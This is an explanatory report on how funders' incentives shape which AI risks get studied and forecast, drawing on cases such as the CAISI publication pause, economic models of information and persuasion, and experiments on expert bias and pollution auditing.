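# How funder incentives shape which AI risks get forecast and studied

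## Who pays for work on AI risk, and four ways a funder can affect it

AI companies, philanthropies and governments fund most research on the dangers of artificial intelligence. This research ranges from testing whether a model can break into a computer network to estimating the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Each funder has its own interests in the results, and those interests may affect what researchers study and what they report.

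A recent example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models and used to publish reports on its findings. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told it to pause those reports, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The testing was expected to continue inside government. Despite the pause, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published results on a Chinese model in July. By November the office had a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) and no permanent head. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, two former officials also described an informal request that its staff report to a White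 House office. The government paid for the tests and decided which results outsiders could learn.

People who worry about funders' influence on AI risk research may mean that funders choose the questions, that they bias the answers, or that the resulting picture of the risk is wrong. Each claim needs its own evidence. Even if funders chose every question and every answer was honest, the picture could mislead by omitting questions that no funder wanted answered. It could also be about right, if the funders chose well.

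### Forecasting a risk and studying it

Forecasting a risk means estimating its probability, date or size, for example by giving a one-in-ten chance that an AI-run cyberattack will black out a major city by 2035. Studying a risk means testing, measuring or explaining something about it now.

UK AISI and CAISI's July report on the Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is a study. The testers had Kimi K3, made by Moonshot AI, attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models, and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Using those scores to estimate the likelihood of a real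 attack takes further judgement, and that estimate is a forecast.

Funders influence forecasting and testing in different ways. A company can do little to stop people from making forecasts, but testers need access to its model. Another laboratory with the same access can rerun a test fairly soon, while nobody can fully check a forecast about 2035 until then, so a forecaster has more room to drift toward what a client would like to hear. Forecasters also draw on studies, so if nobody has paid to measure something, forecasts about it rest more heavily on guesswork.

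### What funders want, and what they pay with

AI companies want to find faults before their customers do, and they benefit from being seen as careful. But evidence of harm could lead to regulation that reduces their profits. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) adds that technology companies control the data a regulator would need. Their budgets are also very large by academic standards. In 2021 the US federal government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent that much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

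Philanthropies (foundations and wealthy donors) generally have no AI product to protect, but they can lose standing if the danger they fund work on turns out to be small or their grants turn out to have made it worse. Some donors have also had a financial stake in AI. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Peter Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind after the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced them. Thiel was then the lead donor to the institute, which was one of the first organisations to work on extinction risk from AI.

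Governments want warning of attacks and accidents, but they also want their own companies to win. The official remit of the US testing office, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes both aims. Its staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and also to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensure US dominance of international standards.

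Support for work on AI risk also includes free access to AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which companies bill for model use), and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all supplied tokens and access. Barnes, who leads METR, has written that the organisation is "not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free access as one example.

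A company that controls access to a model has, in one respect, more power over researchers than a foundation that gives grants. A researcher who loses a grant can apply to another foundation, but only OpenAI can give access to an unreleased OpenAI model. Companies also control the records of how people use their AI products. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) stresses how much of this large-scale usage data they hold, though some of the experts interviewed for it doubted the rigour and neutrality of company research. Within a company, computing power works like a budget. In 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, set up to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. The Next Web reported that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. In this report, "funder" therefore means any body that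 pays for a forecast or study, or that controls the access it depends on.

### The four routes

A funder can affect research by four routes.

1. Choosing the question. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to research Chinese models' alignment with Communist Party talking points, an instruction that Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, quoted in a letter to the Commerce Secretary.
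2. Choosing the people. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts. (Transformer is a news outlet, and its own primary funder is Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic backer of AI safety work.)
3. Pressing on the answer. Four Meta employees alleged to Congress that the company had deleted and edited evidence of risks to children gathered in its own research. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy, Bak-Coleman and colleagues report.
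4. Controlling release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating AI companies had no right to approve the text, but each could redact its own non-public information, or drop out silently before approving any of that information for use.

Most uses of these routes are less dramatic than a sacking. For example, a company that wants an assessment of its model usually picks the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since the British and American institutes test models too, but it describes the private market fairly well.

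The routes also overlap. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not comment. If Kokotajlo was right, control over release affects a project from the start, because a researcher who expects a refusal may soften the paper or pick another topic.

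### Agenda effects and results effects

A funder has an agenda effect when it influences which questions researchers ask, even if they answer every question honestly. It has a results effect when it influences the answer to a question already chosen.

Company research on AI safety is a likely example of an agenda effect. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, it tends to concentrate on work done before a model's release, such as testing and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend), with less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. This pattern doesn't imply that the findings are false or that the public loses by it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) notes that industry's incentives can, but need not, coincide with the public interest. Someone who thinks that loss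 of control over AI is by far the greatest danger may even think the emphasis is right.

A funder can also affect results without fraud. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the statistical standards in several studies of Facebook. Researchers commonly treat a finding as real if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that large when there is no true effect, falls below 0.05. A Meta study of the platform's benefits to well-being used a looser threshold of 0.1. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 election, which Meta staff and academics ran together, applied a stricter correction for the number of outcomes tested. One of them found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers reported no significant effect. The corrected figure would have counted as an effect under the well-being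 study's threshold. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so the contrast does not prove that anyone chose the standard to suit Meta, but it shows that a choice that looks honest can determine whether a study reports an effect.

A funder can also shift the answers a field reaches by choosing whom to fund, without interfering in any study. Suppose that ten scientists sincerely disagree about a product, and the manufacturer gives grants only to the three whose methods tend to find it harmless. Those three publish more, win promotion and train students, so the literature as a whole shifts toward finding the product harmless. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". A company that controls the release of its own studies can also change the apparent answer to a question by withholding the unfavourable ones, or hide the question altogether by withholding them all.

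### What would prove influence

Proving that a funder influenced research requires knowing what researchers would have studied and found without that funder, which nobody can observe. The answer depends on the alternative one imagines. If researchers funded by a company would realistically have had a government grant instead, the company may have steered their work away from something more useful. If they would have had no grant at all, even a lopsided programme may have left the world better informed. A grant can also free up someone else's money for the topics it leaves out, in which case the effect on the whole field is smaller than the effect on the people who took the grant.

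The CAISI case is unusually clear evidence of a funder controlling release, because the same office kept testing while an order changed what it could publish. It is harder to establish the motive. Self-interest is one possible explanation, but there are also four innocent ones, both here and in most of the other cases.

Funders may back work because they believe it is important. A company may spend its safety budget on alignment because its engineers fear misaligned AI, and a funder with the same beliefs and nothing to gain would have spent the money the same way. Ruling out this explanation requires a case where a funder's beliefs and interests would lead it to fund different work, or where its interests changed but its beliefs did not.

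Researchers may also seek out funders who share their views. Campos and Schiff describe donors and researchers in the field of extreme AI risk as having grown up together in one culture, with roots in transhumanism, the online "rationalist" community and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar). Critics have called the result a near-monoculture. Grantees' conclusions will then match donors' opinions even if no grant ever changed anyone's mind. This answers the charge that funders bought opinions, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that they shaped the field, because funders still decide which people with sincere views can work on them full time.

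Some questions are too hard to study, so a lack of research may mean that nobody has a method. Campos and Schiff point out that certain extreme risks may only appear in the future and so "remain inaccessible to study". This explanation is weaker where researchers did plenty of work on an equally hard question once a funder wanted an answer.

Some results are dangerous to publish, which is the most natural defence of the order to CAISI. Officials reportedly feared that people could use new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. An executive order of 2 June had just set up a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models, and it let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supports the order's security aims, still asked in a letter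 for CAISI to resume publishing "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Danger alone does not explain which findings disappeared. If it did, findings about hacking would have disappeared first and harmless ones would have stayed. But CAISI published hacking results for Kimi K3 in July, while its latest evaluations of Chinese models, according to press reports cited by Khanna, no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, which would be of little use to an attacker. CAISI may have published the hacking results because they showed a model well behind its American rivals, which is safer to announce than a new record. The short-staffed office may also have dropped the propaganda tests for lack of time.

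### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can identify when a self-interested funder benefits from not knowing something, which suggests where to look for gaps in research. But it cannot show that any actual funder behaved that way. Randomised experiments come closest to isolating a funder's influence, because when chance decides who works for which side, neither shared views nor prior beliefs can explain a difference between the groups. However, the stakes in these experiments are often small and the subject is seldom AI, so the results may not carry over to research on AI risk.

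Archives of Cold War intelligence estimates and of contract research (work for a paying client who sets or approves the question) hold drafts and memoranda. Historians can sometimes use these to follow pressure on an answer as it happened, and then compare the forecast with the event. The archives cover a limited number of episodes, however, and probably overrepresent scandals. Comparisons of sponsored and independent studies, as in medicine, measure how much the two differ, but scientists who accept a company's money may have differed from their colleagues before they took it. Counts of AI papers by funder show which topics get attention, but can't be used to judge which topics should get it.

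The recorded decisions of today's AI funders are the most direct evidence of how funders influence work on AI risk, but the record consists largely of what funders, leakers and investigators have disclosed. For example, Facebook employees once published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no study the company has published of a measure that failed. An outsider cannot tell whether the bans were the first measure Facebook tried or the first that seemed to work, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect the latter.

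## Theory: when a funder gains from not knowing

Economists usually start from the result that free information cannot hurt someone who decides alone. Suppose a company's new product has an 80% chance of earning $50m and a 20% chance of failing and losing $100m. Releasing it untested earns $20m on average. If a free test could show whether the product would fail, the company would scrap it in that case and release it otherwise, earning $40m on average.

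The value of information is how much better off someone expects to be from learning the answer before deciding, which here is $20m. Hirshleifer (1971) wrote in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that "information is of value only if it can affect action". If even a bad product would earn $5m, the company would release it whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing. Its value could not be negative, because the company can always ignore the result.

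This result assumes that nobody else reacts to the answer. In practice, a regulator may ban the product, a court may award damages, a rival may advertise the finding, and voters may demand a new law, even if the company itself ignores the test.

### Private and social value

Hirshleifer's article is about how the value of information to one person can differ from its value to everyone. In its main example, everybody owns the same claims to next year's corn, which pay 200 units in a good year and 80 in a bad one. People can trade these claims in advance. Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell the 80 bad-year claims, which are about to become worthless, and buy 133 more good-year claims with the money. This gain comes entirely at other people's expense. If everyone learns the news at once, nobody will buy the bad-year claims, so the announcement is worth nothing and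 they all end up with the 200 units they already had.

Public information becomes valuable to society once people can act on it, for example by choosing investments that will pay off in the coming year. Some people may still prefer not to have it. Hirshleifer showed that risk-averse people with different assets would pay an outsider not to reveal the future before they had traded. A flood map is unwelcome in the same way if it comes out before anyone has bought insurance, because the owners of houses it shows will flood can no longer get any.

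These examples assume perfect markets and do not include research funders. But as in the examples, a funder decides based on its own gain or loss, which may have little to do with society's.

### A worked example

In another invented case, a study costs $2m and has a 20% chance of revealing that a company's product does harm. Revealing the harm would save society $100m, counting everyone's gains and losses, but would cost the company $30m in lost sales and repairs.

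- Society expects to gain 20% of $100m, minus the $2m cost, which is $18m.
- The company expects to lose 20% of $30m, plus the $2m cost, which is $8m.

The company therefore does not commission the study. It would refuse the study even if someone else paid for it, because it would still expect to lose $6m, and it would spend up to $6m to stop it.

Now suppose that a harm nobody has studied may come out anyway, after the damage is done. This happens with probability *q* and costs the company $60m, because courts and customers are angrier. Without the study, the company expects to lose 20% × *q* × $60m, or $12*q* million. With the study, it expects to lose $8m, so it commissions the study when *q* is above two thirds.

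Changing one figure at a time shows which policies would help.

| Change to the example | The company commissions the study when *q* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Someone else pays for the study | 50% |
| A harm that surfaces unstudied costs the company $100m | 40% |
| A harm the company finds and reports costs it only $10m | 33% |
| A harm the company finds and reports costs it $50m | Never |

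Liability and outside scrutiny depend on each other. A large penalty for unstudied harms has no effect if *q* is zero, so journalists, whistleblowers and outside evaluators (organisations that test a company's AI models without being owned by it) give companies a reason to look for harms themselves. But scrutiny achieves little if the penalty is small, and because a company cannot lose more than it owns, its incentive to investigate is weaker for the largest disasters. The last row of the table shows that legal rules that punish a company more heavily for harms it knew about can make ignorance cheaper than investigating.

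The value of *q* depends partly on the kind of question. Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge of things everyone will learn in time, such as next year's weather, from discovery of things that stay hidden unless somebody looks for them. A company gains little by avoiding a forecast of something that will soon be obvious, but it can gain a lot by avoiding a study of a slow or scattered harm that nobody would otherwise trace to its product.

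The example leaves out two reasons why companies study their own products. A company that can keep the result private may fix the fault quietly. A clean result may also increase sales. If it were worth more than $10m, the 80% chance of getting one would outweigh the expected $8m loss.

### Under-demanded questions

A question is under-demanded if its answer is worth more than it costs to society as a whole, but not to any funder able to pay for it. The company's refusal does not by itself make the study's question under-demanded, because a foundation or a government might fund the study for $2m. The question is under-demanded if they also have reasons to avoid the answer or would gain too little from it, or if only the company can give access to the data, as may be the case for some effects of released AI products.

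Even funders with nothing to hide often gain too little from an answer to pay for it, because knowledge is a public good: one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Suppose an answer costs $5m and is worth $1.5m to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $15m, but no government that counts only its own citizens' benefit will pay for it alone, and each may wait for another to do so. Selling the answer is a poor solution. Arrow (1959), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, observed that the ideal price of existing information is zero, so any price that repays the cost of producing it will deter some people who could have used it. Governments can avoid the problem by pooling their money. A foundation that cares equally about everyone doesn't face the problem in the same form, though its budget is limited and it too may hope that somebody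 else will pay.

Self-interest can also produce too much research. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run and produces information worth $5 to society. No owner would pay for it alone, but several will share the cost if each is convinced that their own horse is the fastest and expects to win $90 by betting on it. Funders on opposite sides of a dispute about AI might likewise pay for a series of studies because each expects the results to support its side, so a question can be well funded without being valuable.

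### Yes men

The models so far concern whether anyone asks the question. Economists and philosophers have also modelled how an interested or powerful funder can get a skewed answer. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993), this happens even though the person paying wants the truth. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model plainly in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

1. A boss needs an estimate of some number and pays a worker to produce it. The harder the worker tries, the more accurate the estimate.
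2. The boss cannot see how hard the worker tried, and the true number will not be known in time to settle the worker's pay.
3. The boss does have a rough estimate of her own, so she pays more the closer the worker comes to it. This rewards effort, because careful work tends to land nearer the truth, and so does her own estimate.
4. But it also rewards the worker for finding out what she thinks and moving towards it.

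For example, a forecaster's own work may point to a 10% chance of disaster. If the forecaster hears that the client's guess is about 2%, the best-paid answer lies between the two. The client wanted an independent opinion but gets one based partly on her own guess. Prendergast concluded that some firms would do better by dropping performance pay so that their workers stay honest.

The assumption that the truth arrives too late fits long-range forecasts of AI risk, but not tests that another laboratory can rerun. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, proved that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty, so the model explains conformity only where funders use cruder rewards. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objected that firms full of yes men lose money and tend to go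 bankrupt, and that the real problem is in government, where this check is missing. The check would also be weak for AI companies when the forecast concerns a rare catastrophe, since a firm can be wrong about one for years without losing money.

Hanson himself objects that a boss in the situation Prendergast describes should hide her opinion until the worker has given his estimate, yet real bosses with yes men usually make their views clear. He suggests this is because a boss's own superiors will think less of her if her subordinates disagree with her. If he is right, the pressure to conform could be strong in a foundation or ministry where the official who commissions a forecast has to defend it to someone higher up.

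### Persuasion by choice of test

A funder can also get a favourable answer by choosing the test, even if it reports the result in full and its audience knows what the funder is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor wants convictions and chooses how to investigate.

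If an investigation revealed the whole truth, the judge would convict 30 of every 100 defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees "guilty", she correctly infers a 50% chance of guilt and convicts. A result of "innocent" is always right, and it loses the prosecutor no convictions because the judge would have acquitted those defendants anyway. The judge therefore convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, 30 of whom are innocent.

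The judge decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, as many as if she had acquitted everyone, but a better investigation would have let her get all 100 right. A company that needs a skeptical regulator's permission to release an AI model could use the same method, by choosing a test that all safe models and many dangerous ones pass.

The method depends on what the audience knows. Kamenica and Gentzkow's result still holds if the prosecutor can withhold findings, provided the judge knows which investigation took place and can verify what the prosecutor reports. It doesn't cover a company that secretly runs ten tests and publishes one. *Bayesian Persuasion* also assumes that both sides start with the same beliefs, although *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) finds that a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's starting belief can still find a best investigation when there are only two possible truths.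 Extra evidence is a bigger obstacle, because a "guilty" result leaves the judge exactly undecided, so even a weak independent check could change her verdict.

The prosecutor gains because the judge faces a yes-or-no choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who funds a study to influence a politician free to set a policy anywhere on a scale. This lobbyist does best to fund either a completely revealing study or none at all, depending on how closely the lobbyist's preferred policy follows the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this conflicts with the common observation that industry-funded studies favour industry. If slanted studies do benefit their funders, they suggest, the audience may not be fully rational, the funder may be able to distort results afterwards, or the stakes may differ from those in their example.

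### Industrial selection

The previous section described industrial selection, in which a company shifts a field by funding the scientists whose methods already suit it. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) developed the idea from a medical disaster. In the 1970s and 1980s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A cautious group around Harvard wanted to measure whether patients lived longer, which took years. Others measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick measure, and those researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. When one of them, Robert Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts.

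A large trial reported in 1989 that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Researchers who had received industry funding helped lead that trial. Holman and Bruner see no need to assume that money had changed anyone's views.

To check that honest researchers could produce such a result, they simulated a community of 20.

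1. Each researcher repeatedly chooses between giving a drug, which truly succeeds 45% of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time. They choose whichever they currently believe is better, and update their beliefs on their own results and their colleagues'.
2. Each has a method of measuring success that makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is.
3. Now and then a researcher leaves. The replacement learns a method from an existing researcher, most often from one who runs many trials.
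4. A company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method makes the drug look better than it is by a set margin, for example a success rate above 48%.

The funding made the community less likely to settle on the right answer, even when the company paid for few extra trials. It had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because the company then could not favor researchers whose methods suited it. Adding an independent public funder made matters worse if that funder rewarded the most productive researchers, since company money had helped make them productive. Adding the public funder helped if it ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity.

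The researchers in the simulation are honest, but they accept one another's results at face value, and newcomers copy a method without asking whether it works. Real scientists can test a method against the outcome that matters, as the cardiologists eventually did. That will be harder for research on AI catastrophes, where the outcome may never have occurred. Schöppl's *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* used a different model of how scientists exchange arguments to simulate other tactics. In these, a company steered researchers towards experiments that would teach them little, or shared only the misleading results of its private research. Industry influence remained a plausible threat even under very optimistic assumptions about the scientists.

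### Why organisations may avoid accurate forecasts

In all of these models, somebody wants an estimate, even if only to persuade others. Hanson argues that many organisations do not much want accurate forecasts. Hanson's evidence comes largely from trying to sell firms prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as when a project will finish and the odds serve as a forecast. *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011) reports that firms usually accept that these markets are cheap and more accurate than their existing forecasts, but still decline them.

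Hanson's explanation is that accurate forecasts get in the way of other things managers need. A manager has to keep a coalition behind a project, and a falling forecast may break up that coalition. A team works hardest when it thinks success is possible but not certain, so a forecast of near-certain failure reduces effort. When a project fails, its managers want to say that nobody could have foreseen it. A public record of warnings takes that excuse away, and according to Overcoming Bias' *Fail Faster*, senior managers tolerate the excuse because they want to use it too. An AI company or a government agency could have the same reason to avoid a published probability of disaster.

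Other explanations are more mundane. Samotsvety's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), by a group of professional forecasters, says that corporate prediction markets will normally have negligible impact if they do not change decisions, however accurate they are. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, by a consultant who has advised organisations against them, says that they often improve accuracy only on questions the organisation cares less about, because good betting questions have to be simple and easy to settle. Hanson accepts part of this. In notes published in 2014 by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he said that decision-makers do not always know how to act on a forecast, and that forecasts of the consequences of each available choice would be more useful.

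People may also avoid bad news because it is unpleasant. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models organisations whose members feel better now when their future looks good, and shows how they can fall into collective denial. Even free, private information can hurt such people, so the result about the lone decision-maker no longer applies.

The forecasts an organisation turns down can help separate these explanations. If forecasts are merely not worth the trouble, managers should accept them when they take little effort and bear on a real decision. If managers fear the record, they should resist most strongly on projects that are already in difficulty. Hanson's best example is Microsoft. In *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint*, Hanson (2007) reports that markets on project schedules there produced large gains in information but met with little interest. This is only one company, and Hanson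 was promoting the product, but schedules matter to a software firm, so it is harder to attribute the lack of interest to unimportant questions.

Hanson proposes making forecasts routine. Few managers could refuse to keep ordinary accounts without looking as if they had something to hide, and he hopes that refusing a forecast will one day look equally suspicious.

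## Experiments in which the paying side was assigned at random

When experts agree with whoever pays them, the funder may have picked people who already agreed with it, as the company did in Holman and Bruner's simulation. There are signs of such sorting among forensic psychologists, who assess defendants for American courts. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 of them whose death-penalty cases they would take. About 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. On average, that 9% opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 68% who would work for anyone.

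Random assignment removes this explanation, because groups drawn by lot start with the same mix of opinions, apart from chance.

### Forensic psychologists

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues randomly assigned practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to the prosecution or the defence without telling them they were in an experiment. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training in two standard tools for rating how dangerous an offender is. In return, the trainees agreed to score case files at $100 each for what they believed was a real legal case. Three weeks later, 108 of the 118 came back and met a lawyer. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence, talked to them for 15 minutes from that side's point of view, and left. They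 all then scored the same offenders.

One tool, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, requires scorers to judge such things as whether the offender is "glib". On the three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's, on a scale where 30 is the usual threshold for psychopathy. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement between scorers would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%.

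The other tool, the Static-99R, requires less judgement, and the gap was smaller. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013) reports that it was statistically significant in only one of four cases. If the same holds for AI, a count of the steps a model completes in a simulated cyberattack should be harder to bias than an opinion on whether the model was trying to deceive its testers.

The experts' fees did not depend on their scores, so outright corruption is an unlikely explanation. The experts also seem to have been unaware of the effect. When the researchers sent them their results, the experts tended to think other kinds of expert were the vulnerable ones. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

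The experiment had no group working for a neutral client, so it cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. The experts were also both hired by a side and heard from that side's lawyer, and either could have caused the gap. Murrie stressed that not every expert in the study showed bias.

A newer experiment included a neutral client, the court, and found weaker results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 people in Germany a summary of a child sexual abuse case. All had some training in judging whether a witness is credible, though more than half were still students. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to work for the defence, the court or the accessory prosecution (the alleged victim's side). The groups did not differ significantly in how credible they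 rated the allegation, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against it than those working for the accessory prosecution. A client may therefore influence the reasons an expert gives without changing the expert's conclusion.

### A lawsuit with assigned sides

In a series of experiments on a lawsuit, people forecast an award that a judge had already set, so there was a known correct answer, unlike with the scores for Murrie's offenders. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car, for which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. They randomly assigned each student to be the plaintiff or the defendant. Before negotiating with an opponent, the students guessed what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and they earned money or course credit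 for guessing close to the actual award of $30,560.

Plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than defendants', even though both sides had the same facts and a reason to be accurate. The students seem to have believed their own guesses. 35% of pairs failed to settle within the half hour allowed and had to accept the judge's ruling, even though every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in fees, which counted against their course grades.

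*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), an earlier experiment on the same lawsuit by the same three researchers and Colin Camerer, varied whether people learned their side before or after reading the case. Those who learned it beforehand settled less often, which suggests that the bias enters while people are weighing the evidence. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Their statistical analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect, so their description of the replication as successful seems generous. The gap between the two sides' forecasts is better established than the benefit of telling people their side only after they have read the evidence.

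Warnings do little to reduce the bias. Babcock and colleagues found earlier that telling people about the bias made them expect it in their opponents but not in themselves. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an unpublished experiment in which people investigated a cheating case for either a university or the accused student. They favoured their own side despite instructions to be fair and objective.

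Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better in the 1997 study. It cut the gap between the two sides' guesses to $4,676, which was not significantly different from zero, and only 4% of pairs then failed to settle. But similar exercises have mostly failed with people acting as expert witnesses. Otzipka and Volbert found no significant difference when they had half their participants use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method designed for intelligence analysts that uses a grid to compare each piece of evidence with every possible explanation.

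These participants were mostly students playing assigned roles for small rewards. Babcock's participants were also parties to the dispute, whereas an AI forecaster is more like a hired adviser. The results make it plausible that a client's side can sway an honest forecast, but we can't estimate from them how large the effect would be on a professional forecast about AI.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

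If experts lean towards whoever hires them, one remedy is to stop the party being examined from hiring them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of this remedy, run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reports, and could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row.

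These safeguards did not work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than the estimated cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably skipped some of them. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit. Independent engineers who measured the same factories found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

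The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to new rules. They chose an auditor for each of these factories at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a common pool. Engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning (back-checks), typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

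By the end of the second year, auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, and readings still clustered just below the limit.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues say this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for extreme violations.

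### Which changes worked

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can credit only the package. They also looked for hints about each part.

| Change | What was new | Evidence of its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Factories could no longer shop for a lenient auditor | None |
| Pooled pay | A flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work | None for the pool itself. The extra income alone is an unlikely cause, since the same firms stayed less truthful under the old rules |
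| Back-checks | Engineers repeated 20% of readings | Tentative: firms that had recently faced a check reported more accurately for factories under the old rules |
| Accuracy bonuses | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy | Suggestive: reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, but they began for every auditor in the scheme at once |

Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution from the start of the first year, before there were any bonuses. The other three changes together therefore had some effect, although auditors may already have expected inaccurate work to hurt them. The 80% figure comes from the end of the second year and reflects all four changes.

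Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories choose their auditors, those known to be lenient will win business even with checks. An auditor assigned at random will skip measurements if the fee does not cover them. The study does not show that a common pool would work on its own.

### What would carry over to AI

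AI companies that choose their own outside evaluators create a similar conflict of interest. Assigning evaluators at random would stop a company from dropping one whose last report it disliked, which would be useful even if there were only a few evaluators.

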